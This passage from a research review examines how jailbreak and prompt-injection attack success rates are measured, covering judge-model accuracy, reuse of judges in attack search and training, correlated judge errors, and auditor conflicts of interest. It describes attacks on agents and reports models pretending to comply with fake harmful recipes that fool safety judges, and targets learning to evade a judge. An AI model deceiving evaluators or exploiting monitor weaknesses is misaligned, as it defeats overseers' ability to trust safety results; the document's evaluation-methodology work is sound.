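The judge may miss an even larger share in the full test. For the two models that attackers often broke, the researchers labelled equal numbers of responses that the judge had marked as successes and failures. The published rates imply that about 58 of the roughly 405 responses marked as failures in the whole sample were harmful. If that share held in a test where the judge marked only 10% of responses as successes, the judge would miss more than half of the actual successes. The researchers relabelled only the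 responses on which people and the judge had disagreed, so the relabelling could raise the agreement but not lower it.

Other checks of large models found higher agreement, but on smaller samples. In *RedDarwin* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with one annotator on 95 of 100 responses and with another on 96, and it labelled slightly more responses as successes than either annotator did. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 96% agreement for GPT-4 on 100 responses. *DoubtProbe* (2026) reports 98.3% for GPT-4o, but this is probably slightly too high because GPT-4o was the best of several models compared on the same responses.

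Samples of this size can't show that a judge is accurate enough to measure a low attack success rate. The set used to check GPT-4 contained 51 harmless responses. Even if GPT-4 had flagged none of them as harmful, its false-positive rate could be as high as 5.7% at 95% confidence, which is several times a reported attack success rate of 1%.

A large or well-known model isn't always the better judge. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o-mini. *ATTCK-R* estimates that GPT-OSS-20B counts 12% of failed attacks as successes and misses 15% of successful ones, and that the resulting error in the success rate is about 2.5 percentage points. With those error rates, the error is that small only if the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%. If no attacks worked, the measured success rate would still be 12%.

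### How far people can be trusted

People often disagree about harm as well. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73 in *ATTCK-R* and 0.80 in FAR.AI's study. A related measure reached 0.97 for the 100 responses used to check GPT-4, so those responses were probably clear-cut and therefore easier for a judge too. *ATTCK-R* discarded 21 of its 300 conversations because of disagreements. Leaving out disputed cases makes the reference labels cleaner, but a judge will still have to score such cases in a real test.

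Part of the disagreement is about definitions. FAR.AI's labellers counted a response as harmful only if it gave specific, actionable guidance, while Mu counted partial successes as successes in one of the two sets. Some responses would count as harmful under only one of these rules, so an auditor can't simply pool labels from different studies. In *TRAP* (2026), three annotators used the same definition as two of the judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, and didn't see the judges' verdicts. This makes any disagreements easier to interpret.

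Labelling responses on technical subjects takes expertise that most labellers lack. FAR.AI's labellers were experienced at attacking models but were not biologists or chemists. They judged whether a response was specific enough for an expert to check, not whether it was correct. FAR.AI also had two specialists review each attack goal, and even they partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where the same information often has legitimate uses.

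Correctness matters because some models give answers that look harmful but don't work. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) describe a model that responded to a harmful request with a recipe for chemicals that do not exist. They asked more than 80 models to write such fake answers and scored the results with eight common judges. The fakes fooled all eight judges, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones.

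The models in that test were instructed to fake, so the test doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted. In a separate test, the researchers gave each model an explicit choice between refusing, complying and pretending to comply. Many preferred to pretend, while others, including GPT-5, almost never did. The researchers could detect the deception from the models' internal activity, but an outside auditor would need access to that activity to use the same method.

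Non-experts can't spot such fakes reliably, so two of them may agree and both be wrong. In a check of 80 altered responses, Gao found that superficial wording had twice misled a human annotator in the same way as the automated judges. A convincing fake counts as a successful attack if the claim is only that the model did not refuse, which was what the Coin Flip labellers were looking for. Establishing that the model gave an attacker any useful help takes an expert or a practical test.

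### Agents whose actions leave a record

An attack on a software agent that can run commands, send messages or change files often aims to make it take a specific action. People can then check the agent's logs and files for that action, which is usually easier than deciding whether a piece of text is dangerous.

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-as-Skill*, studied agents that load "skills", reusable packages of instructions and scripts that an attacker can tamper with. One automated judge decided which attacks were good enough to include in the test set, and another scored the final results. People then checked samples of both judges' verdicts against the record of what the agent had done. An attack counted as a success only if the intended effect had occurred, so an agent that merely read the malicious instructions had not failed. Each sample contained equal numbers of verdicts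 of success and failure:

| Judge | Successes confirmed | Failures confirmed | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the test set | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Scoring the final results | 96% | 100% | 98% |

Every error was a false alarm. The test set contains 206 attacks that the paper describes as confirmed. If 12% of the attacks that the first judge marked as successful had failed, about 25 of those 206 had not worked when the judge accepted them.

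People found no successes that the judges had missed, but this is weaker evidence than the 100% figures make it seem. The published percentages are consistent with people having read about 50 failure verdicts for each judge. If they read 50 and found no misses, up to 5.8% of the judge's failure verdicts could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. In one test of the paper's own defence, the judge reported a success rate of 10.4%. After allowing for false alarms and that many misses, the true rate could be about 15%.

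Two other audits of agents and injected instructions found the same pattern. In *SynChain* (2026), people who had not seen the judge's verdicts agreed with them on 96 of 100 records of agent activity, and all four disagreements were false alarms by the judge. The paper reports no evidence of a systematic difference (McNemar test, p = 0.125), but that test cannot reach significance with fewer than six disagreements.

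*PISmith* (2026) covers attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads. Two annotators agreed with each other on all 200 cases and with the judge on 196. In the other four, the judge had counted the attack as successful although the response carried out the instructions only partly or ambiguously. The paper divides these four errors by all 200 cases and gives the result, 2%, as an upper bound on the false-positive rate. The denominator should include only failed attacks, so the observed rate was above 2% even before allowing for sampling error.

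Automated checks of the outcome can avoid the need to interpret text, but they are only as trustworthy as the records they use. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, a preprint from the company OmiCore, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) found that an attacker could fake such checks when they relied on evidence the attacker could write. They also found that using an independent source of evidence prevented this.

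## Whether the scoring judge must be separate from attack search and model training

A developer may already have a judge model that it used to train the target or runs as a filter on the deployed model's output. Using the same judge to guide the attacks and score the results saves money and keeps the definition of harm consistent. But each kind of reuse biases the reported success rate, and not always in the same direction.

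### Three kinds of reuse

Using the same judge to guide the attack search and score the results makes the measured success rate too high. The search tends to select responses that the judge scores too highly, and the judge then counts those responses as successes.

Reusing the scoring judge to train the target makes the measured rate of harmful responses too low. Suppose the target gives 100 harmful responses in 10,000 attempts, and the judge catches 90 of them. If the developer trains the target until the judge flags nothing, the other ten may remain, so the measured rate would be zero when the true rate could be 0.1%. The training has still made the target much safer. In a worse case, the target learns to give harmful responses in a form the judge misses, and the true rate hardly falls. A claim that a new version is safer is especially unreliable if the developer trained only that version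 against the judge, because the judge's error rates then differ between the two versions.

Reusing the scoring judge as the output filter makes the measured rate zero by construction. With the same figures, the filter blocks 90 of the harmful responses and lets ten through, and the judge then flags none of the rest, however good the attacks are. If the filter blocks only responses with very high scores, the rate falls towards zero without reaching it. The filter should be part of the tested system, because real attackers face it too, but a different judge, human or automated, has to score what gets past it.

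A different judge will make its own errors. If it also catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will find about nine of the ten harmful responses that got through, plus 98 harmless ones. The reported rate would rise from zero to 1.1%, about ten times the true rate, so the auditor would still have to correct for false alarms.

### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

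Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent and the attacker makes 100 attempts at each goal, the share of goals with at least one flagged response is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation for 50 attempts and get 39.5%. They conclude that testing a judge on individual responses is not enough if its scores will also be used to select responses.

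Suppose that one response in 1,000 is harmful and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.01. In 100,000 responses, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 8% of flagged responses are harmful. If a second judge of equal quality makes independent errors, it will confirm 81 of the 90 and about ten of the 999. Of the responses flagged by both judges, 89% will then be harmful. If the second judge makes exactly the same errors as the first, it will confirm all 1,089 flags, and the harmful share will stay at 8%.

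The second judge helps only if a response has to pass both judges. If the second judge scores all 100 responses to each goal and any single pass counts as reaching the goal, it also has 100 chances of a false alarm. The measured success rate against the model that never fails would again be 63%.

Reuse can also make the search stop too early, because some attack methods stop as soon as the judge flags a response. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, the first flag comes after about 92 attempts on average. The developer would report a success rate of almost 100%, but people who read the flagged responses would confirm only 8% of them. If the search had continued to 1,000 attempts per goal, the judge would have flagged about 11 responses per goal, and at least one of them would have been real for 59% of goals.

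A separate scoring judge can identify the false alarms in that example, but it can't find the failures that the search never reached. To find those, the search has to continue after a flag, or a second judge has to confirm the flag before the search stops.

### What the theory of reuse implies

Statisticians have studied a similar problem with test data. Analysts usually measure a classifier's accuracy on a holdout set, which they don't use for training. If they use the result to choose their next classifier, later results on the same set may be too favourable.

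*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this in a simulation with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The simulated analyst used the holdout set both to help choose 500 attributes and to test the finished classifier, and the reported accuracy was over 63%.

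One of their results shows that if the earlier steps reveal k bits about the holdout set, the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^k times the chance on fresh data. The same reasoning applies to random errors by a judge. Choosing one of ten responses reveals at most log₂10 bits, so a false-positive rate of 1% can rise to at most 10%. The exact figure is 9.6%. With 100 responses, the limit reaches 100% and offers no protection.

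Dwork and colleagues also showed that a holdout set can sometimes be reused safely. With their "reusable holdout", the analyst normally learns only that the training and holdout results roughly agree, and gets a correction with random noise added when they don't. In the simulation, this prevented the falsely high accuracy.

Reusing a judge is only partly like reusing a holdout set. Results on a reused holdout set can mislead because of accidents of sampling, which a fresh set from the same source won't repeat. But a judge's errors are partly systematic, and a different judge may share them. The theory is therefore a good reason to distrust a reused judge, but replacing the judge may not solve the problem.

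Work on over-optimisation deals with systematic errors more directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which score the quality of a response. They used a large reward model in place of human opinion and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised responses against a small model, either by choosing the best of n responses or by reinforcement learning, which trains the responding model to score higher. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

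For the best of n, the change in the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the responses from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small reward model. (More exactly, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.) The true gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears entirely at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

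The fall suggests that optimisation found responses that the small model systematically overrated. Simple random noise alone would not explain it. If true quality and the noise were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain would be real, and true quality would continue to rise with the score. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A larger responding model did not make it noticeably worse.

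The same effect can bias red teaming in either direction. Responses can be less harmful than the judge rates them if an attack search has maximised the judge's harm score, and more harmful if training has minimised it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a judge can withstand. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality is at most

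σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons used to train the judge, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the limit stops rising. For the best of n responses, K is about log n − 1, so a judge trained on ten times as many comparisons can usefully choose among about ten times as many responses.

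Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human opinion and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A formula of this kind explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. Like the 2022 experiments, theirs measured general quality rather than harm and treated another model's scores as the truth. They are good evidence that optimizing against an imperfect judge can make its scores unreliable, but they don't show how many attempts this would take for a particular safety judge.

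### How independent a second judge is likely to be

Models from different companies often make the same errors, so choosing a judge from another company may not make its errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer added about two percentage points to the rate of matching wrong answers on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

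The results for the latest models are worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured the correlation between judges' errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average was 0.56 on a general test of choosing the better answer and 0.60 on a safety-related one, so the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Errors by leading models from different companies were about as closely correlated as errors by three Gemini models. On the general test, the correlation between a leading model and a small open model was only 0.07.

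The table applies these correlations to the judges in the earlier calculation, each with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%. The last column is for a model that never fails, with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. The search judge selects one response per goal, and the second judge scores only that response.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Share of responses flagged by both that are harmful, if 1 in 1,000 is | Goals wrongly counted as reached, out of 100 |
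|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 89% | 0.6 |
| 0.07 (a leading model and a small open one) | 51% | 5 |
| 0.21 (ten judges built from small open models) | 28% | 14 |
| 0.56 (three leading models from different companies) | 13% | 36 |
| 1 (the same judge twice) | 8% | 63 |

Even a small correlation between judges' errors removes much of the benefit, because false alarms are so rare that independent judges would hardly ever share one. The correlations come from tasks where judges choose between two answers, not from scoring attacks, so the middle rows are only illustrations.

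The small open models were also much less accurate, averaging 66% compared with 92% for the three leading models. A weak judge can still be better for confirming the search judge's flags. If the second judge misses 20% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, but its errors are independent of the search judge's, 26% of the responses flagged by both are harmful. That is twice the share for a strong judge whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the search judge's.

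Using a different type of judge may not make errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on grading work against written criteria. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. One possible cause, according to the paper, is disagreement among the human raters. If a human label is wrong, two judges that are both right will seem to share an error, so measured correlations may be somewhat too high.

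Judges may also favour related models. Kim and colleagues used each company's most accurate model as a judge and marked other models' answers correct if they matched the judge's own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, and some did so especially for models from the same company, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

In red teaming, a similar bias would lower the measured attack success rate if a judge and a related target both treated the same harmful response as acceptable. But Kim and colleagues did not test judgements of harm, and the re-scoring in *AgentRedBench* could not separate this bias from a judge's possible preference for its own attacks.

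### Experiments with a separate scorer

Chouldechova and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a reused judge and a separate one. They repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, with 100 harmful requests and 49 responses to each at every randomness setting. In one analysis, an attack counted as a success if the judge accepted any of the 49 responses. In the other, a separate scoring model chose one response, and the judge scored only that one. The success rate was only modestly lower with the separate scorer.

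The separate scorer could not have raised the rate, because whenever the judge accepts the chosen response, it has accepted at least one of the 49. Only the size of the drop is informative, and a small drop has two possible explanations. Reusing the judge may have added few false successes, or the scorer may have chosen responses that the judge also wrongly accepted. The second explanation is plausible because Huang and colleagues built both models and trained them in the same way on different data from the same source. A large drop would have been ambiguous too, since the scorer might have failed to choose real successes. Human labels could have distinguished these explanations, but the comparison had none.

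Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence that a judge can share mistakes with the model that selects responses, even when the two are separate. They used the judge from Huang and colleagues, again with a separate model to choose the response. In one test, they attacked Vicuna 7B, an older open model, by translating 50 requests into less common languages. They read the 50 chosen responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The judge counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those successes were false.

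In another test, they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack wording and sampled 100 responses to each. The success rate was 80% with a separate scorer and judge. It was 50% when Qwen3-30B did both jobs, scoring all 100 responses and keeping the highest score for each request. One author's informal reading put the rate at about 42%, closer to Qwen3-30B's result. One person's reading without written criteria is a weak reference, but the result suggests that a judge's accuracy can matter more than its separation.

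Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B both to guide the search in one of their attacks, PAIR, and to judge the final results. The attack's average success rate over three targets was 21% according to Qwen3-30B and 46% according to the judge from Huang and colleagues, which had no part in the search. Reusing Qwen3-30B did not visibly inflate the result, perhaps because the search tried at most nine responses per goal, but the two judges differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of reuse. Nguyen and colleagues still recommend separating the final judge from the one that guides the attack where possible, and acknowledge that they did not do so.

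*MT-JailBench* (2026) tested attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. It compared the success rates reported under each attack's own judge with the rates when three judges all had to agree that the attack had succeeded. The rates dropped most for two attacks whose own judges were lenient. This fits the idea that an attack's own judge can overstate its success rate, but requiring agreement also rejects real successes. Three independent judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.9, would all recognise only 73% of them. Human labels are more convincing on this point, as with Best-of-N in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

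### When separation is necessary and when it is enough

The strictest rule would require a scoring judge that was not used in the attack search, the model training or the filter. Nobody knows in advance which of a judge's mistakes a search or training run will exploit, and tests on ordinary responses may not reveal them. Adding a second automated judge is also an easy way to check whether the result depends on the choice of judge.

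Using a separate scoring judge does not guarantee accurate scores, because the second judge may share the first one's errors or add false alarms of its own. It is also not always necessary. Experts can confirm that a particular failure exists by reading one response, regardless of which judge found it. An auditor can even estimate an attack success rate with a reused judge if people label enough of the responses.

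A looser rule would let developers search with any judge as long as a different one scores the results. One advantage is that the search judge's false alarms, though they waste effort, don't count toward the reported rate unless the scoring judge makes the same errors. Another is that the developer can search with whichever judge finds the most real failures, without worrying about how good its measured rate will look.

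The looser rule fails if the developer also trained the target against the search judge. Suppose one response in 1,000 is still harmful after training and the search judge misses all of these. In 1,000 attempts at a goal, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful response. But if the search saves only one response per goal and its judge scores the harmful ones no higher than the rest, the saved response will be harmful only 0.1% of the time. Even a perfect scoring judge would then report a rate of 0.1%, because it scores only the saved response for each goal. Separating the search judge from training can therefore matter more for trusting a clean result than separating it from scoring.

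The most permissive rule would allow any reuse of the judge, provided that people label a random sample of the final responses. The statistical argument for this rule is strong, because a correction based on such a sample does not require the judge to be accurate or independent. The sample can also be small. In the example of a model that never fails, the judge wrongly counts 63 of 100 goals as reached. If people read 20 of those 63 responses at random and find nothing harmful, at most seven of the 63 can be real at 95% confidence, so the reported rate is mostly false alarms.

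The sample also has to include unflagged responses, especially if the developer trained the target against that judge. If the claim is about how often the model fails, the sample should come from the whole log, including responses the search discarded.

With reliable human labels, an audit can estimate a failure rate without a separate judge, but a separate judge can make rare failures much easier to find. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful and the original judge misses all the harmful ones. People would have to read 2,995 random responses for a 95% chance of seeing one. If a different judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1% selects the responses they read, and its errors are independent of the original judge's, they would need to read only 35. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.56, they would need to read about 80.

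## Field studies of auditors paid by the firms they audit

Human labels and separate judges help prevent mistakes in an audit, but they don't stop an auditor from misreporting results to please the developer. The best evidence on whether auditors report differently when paid by the firms they audit comes from other industries, especially from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

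### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

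*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different audit system, run with the regulator. The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely the original readings matched these "backchecks". The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least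 accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the paper's regression results:

| | According to backchecks | According to auditors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

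The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Assuming auditors almost never reported a violation that wasn't there, they hid about 65% of violations under the old system and 14% under the new one. An auditor under the old system was therefore like a judge with a sensitivity of about 35%.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the change can't be due only to the new system attracting firms that were more honest.

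Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. For one common measure of water pollution, a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves it. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Honest reports put those plants at the greatest risk of punishment, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly above.

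### Several reforms at once

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and backchecks as a package, and their sample was too small to test each part separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show that having someone other than the client pay is alone enough to make an auditor honest.

They argue that higher fees, backchecks and random assignment depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and still skip the readings. Backchecks do little if plants can still choose lenient auditors, and assigning auditors at random won't help much if the fee doesn't cover the work.

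Some non-experimental evidence suggests that individual parts of the new system had an effect. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, while the old system showed no such jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors in the old system became more accurate after a backcheck at one of their plants, even though their clients still chose and paid them.

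Repeat measurement was also the only way to show that the reports were false. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, 73% of auditors' readings in the old system were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the backchecks were in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Without the backchecks, the auditors' readings could have meant that plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or that the regulator had set the limit to suit them.

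### Changing the payer

Studies of other markets provide evidence on separate parts of the package, but without random assignment. The clearest change in who pays occurred in credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

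Before S&P switched to charging issuers, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P did. Afterwards the gap disappeared because S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating, as one would expect from a conflict of interest. The effect lowered a bond's interest rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

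But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Comparing S&P with Moody's shows that S&P's ratings rose, but it doesn't show which agency was right. According to *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to those that charged investors. If S&P had been too strict before 1974, its new ratings could have been both higher and more accurate.

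*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises preliminary evidence that credit raters paid by investors also tend to favour their clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, whose scrutiny seems to have restrained the raters.

Duflo and colleagues found some sign of a similar restraint in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even under the old system. But reputation has not always been enough. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's both settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities that contributed to the financial crisis.

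### Changing who assigns the auditor

South Korea has tried several ways of matching auditors to companies. Until 1984 a professional body assigned auditors, and critics said they had no incentive to improve. Companies then chose their own, and critics blamed competition for poor audits. From 1991 the financial regulator chose the auditor for certain companies, mostly those it considered risky, though these companies still paid the fees. Other companies continued to choose their own auditors.

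Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, studied listed companies from 1993 to 2008 and found no consistent improvement when the regulator chose the auditor. Regulator-appointed auditors charged about 29% more, after adjusting for differences between companies, but worked fewer hours. Their clients also had larger discretionary accruals (the part of reported profit that depends heavily on managers' estimates), which researchers often take as a sign of weaker auditing. Other measures were mixed or showed no clear difference.

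These measures are indirect, and there was no equivalent of a backcheck to establish the correct figures. The way the regulator selected companies could also bias the comparison. An earlier study of the same system, *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, reached the opposite conclusion about accruals. Bae and colleagues reproduced its result only when they compared companies under the rule with companies that had never been under it. The result changed when they also compared the same companies in years with and without a regulator-appointed auditor.

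Another weakness is that more than half of these appointments lasted only a year, so an appointed auditor could hope that the client would keep it on afterwards, as about half of clients did. Bae and colleagues found similar results for appointments lasting more than three years, when rotation rules would have removed the auditor anyway.

In 2019 Korea introduced a more regular system, in which a company chooses its auditor for six years and the regulator then chooses for three. Kim and Kim found that the system was associated with better financial reporting. But Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* describes data in which accruals had already fallen in the year before the new auditor arrived. Companies argued that the prospect of a change of auditor had caused the improvement, regardless of who chose the new one. If they are right, part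 of the benefit may have come from knowing that another auditor would soon examine the same accounts.

### Adding a second check

In the United States, companies choose and pay their auditors, but since 2002 a national board, the PCAOB, has inspected the auditors' work. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a review of audit systems with recommendations for AI, cites a study that found that auditors open to these inspections produced better audits than auditors the board was not allowed to inspect. Most of the auditors it could not inspect worked for foreign companies, so other differences could have contributed. Another study cited in the review found that inspections improved quality by pushing weaker auditors out of the market.

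Together with the Gujarat results, this suggests that a credible second check can improve audits even when the client pays. There is weaker evidence that reports become more accurate when only the payer or only the assigner changes. *Outsider Oversight* nevertheless recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors or that a central fund pay them. It cites the Gujarat experiment as evidence about payment, but the experiment supports the whole package of changes better than it supports either change alone.

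### What carries over to red teaming

Two people measuring pollution with the same instrument should get similar results, but honest readers often disagree about whether a response is harmful, so a disagreement alone doesn't prove dishonesty. If both readers use the same criterion, the direction of their disagreements can help reveal leniency, because a lenient auditor will often miss successful attacks that the second reader finds but rarely find ones that the second reader misses. Red-teaming results are easier to check in one respect, because a stored response stays the same, whereas pollution could change in the ten days between a typical audit visit and its backcheck.

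Backchecks are much less efficient when failures are rare. In Gujarat's old system, 20 repeated readings would have included about six false reports of compliance. If an AI auditor leaves out ten successful attacks in a log of 1,000 responses, a second reader who checks 20 at random has an 18% chance of finding any. A reader who checks 200, the same proportion as in Gujarat, would find two on average, but an honest auditor could easily have missed two.

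Re-reading the log also can't reveal that an auditor barely tried to break the model, because every verdict in it could still be correct. This is equivalent to an auditor never visiting the plant. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes what is being inspected and checks whether the report reflects the change. They considered backchecks a good substitute because pollution varies on its own. In red teaming, someone could apply the proposal directly by including a positive control, a model with a known fault, among the models the auditor tests.

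Random assignment needs a reasonable number of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. AI developers may have to choose from a much smaller group, a problem that *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists as a possible source of conflicts of interest.

With few developers, an auditor can also hardly avoid depending on each of them for revenue. Brundage and colleagues point out that limits of 10% or 15% on the revenue from any one client may be hard to meet. An auditor with six equally large clients would get about 17% of its revenue from each. They suggest setting a higher limit or having auditors take on work outside frontier AI. A small market could also help, since Duflo and colleagues think auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations. But they add that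 recent US experience suggests this incentive doesn't keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

Many of the people able to test advanced models have worked for the companies that make them, which creates another conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts hold shares in these companies. Paying auditors from a central fund would not remove that financial interest. Random assignment could also send someone who holds shares in one developer to audit a competitor, giving them a reason to judge it harshly.

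The fall in pollution may be harder to reproduce than the improvement in reporting. Plants had reason to expect penalties once the regulator received honest reports, and a developer that faces no penalty has less reason to fix what an auditor finds. Plants could also avoid an honest report by filing none. Although the audit was compulsory, around three in ten plants filed no report each year, and the new system did not clearly increase filing.

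### The case for client-paid auditors

A developer may give more access to an auditor it has chosen and trusts. According to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), private auditors appointed by a public body would probably have fewer conflicts of interest, but they may see less of the evidence than the public body could, and the appointment process may cause delays. Being paid by the developer doesn't guarantee an auditor access, though. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit that, according to *Outsider Oversight*, covered the documentation for only one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models.

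Long relationships can also save money because an auditor who already knows a developer's systems doesn't have to learn them again. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this learning is expensive. But *Outsider Oversight* cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before.

Independent audits also need a source of funding. Duflo and colleagues estimated the gross cost of their system at about US$1,300 per plant and tentatively compared this with US$7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They had raised the money for the central pool for the study, so the experiment didn't test a permanent source of funding. In the opinion piece *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on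 general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company.

Under their plan, developers would no longer control who assesses them or the fee. The plan also calls for rotating assessors and having a second person check the work, but it doesn't specify repeat testing by another organisation. Based on the evidence from Gujarat, that would be a serious omission. If a common fund proves impossible, developers could pay a flat fee in advance, while an outside body chooses the auditor and has someone else repeat part of the work.

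## What AI developers disclose and what outside evaluators have checked

Even an independent auditor needs enough information to check a result, and developers' reports have often left out basic counts. Outside evaluators have mostly run their own tests, which don't show whether the developer scored its attacks correctly.

### Missing counts

Kaur looked for exact counts in nine reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published on their models between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result came with both the number of harmful cases and the number of trials. It was probably Anthropic's figure of four of 328 prompts for Claude 2, because that report was among the nine. None of the reports described how the trials depended on one another.

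Readers can't tell how precise a percentage is without the number of successes and attempts behind it. A success rate of 1% could come from 10 successes in 1,000 attempts or from one in 100. With one in 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%.

The review is weak evidence about current practice. Kaur calls it preliminary, doesn't explain what counted as a result, and is preparing a fuller audit. The newest of the nine reports is from May 2025, several model generations ago.

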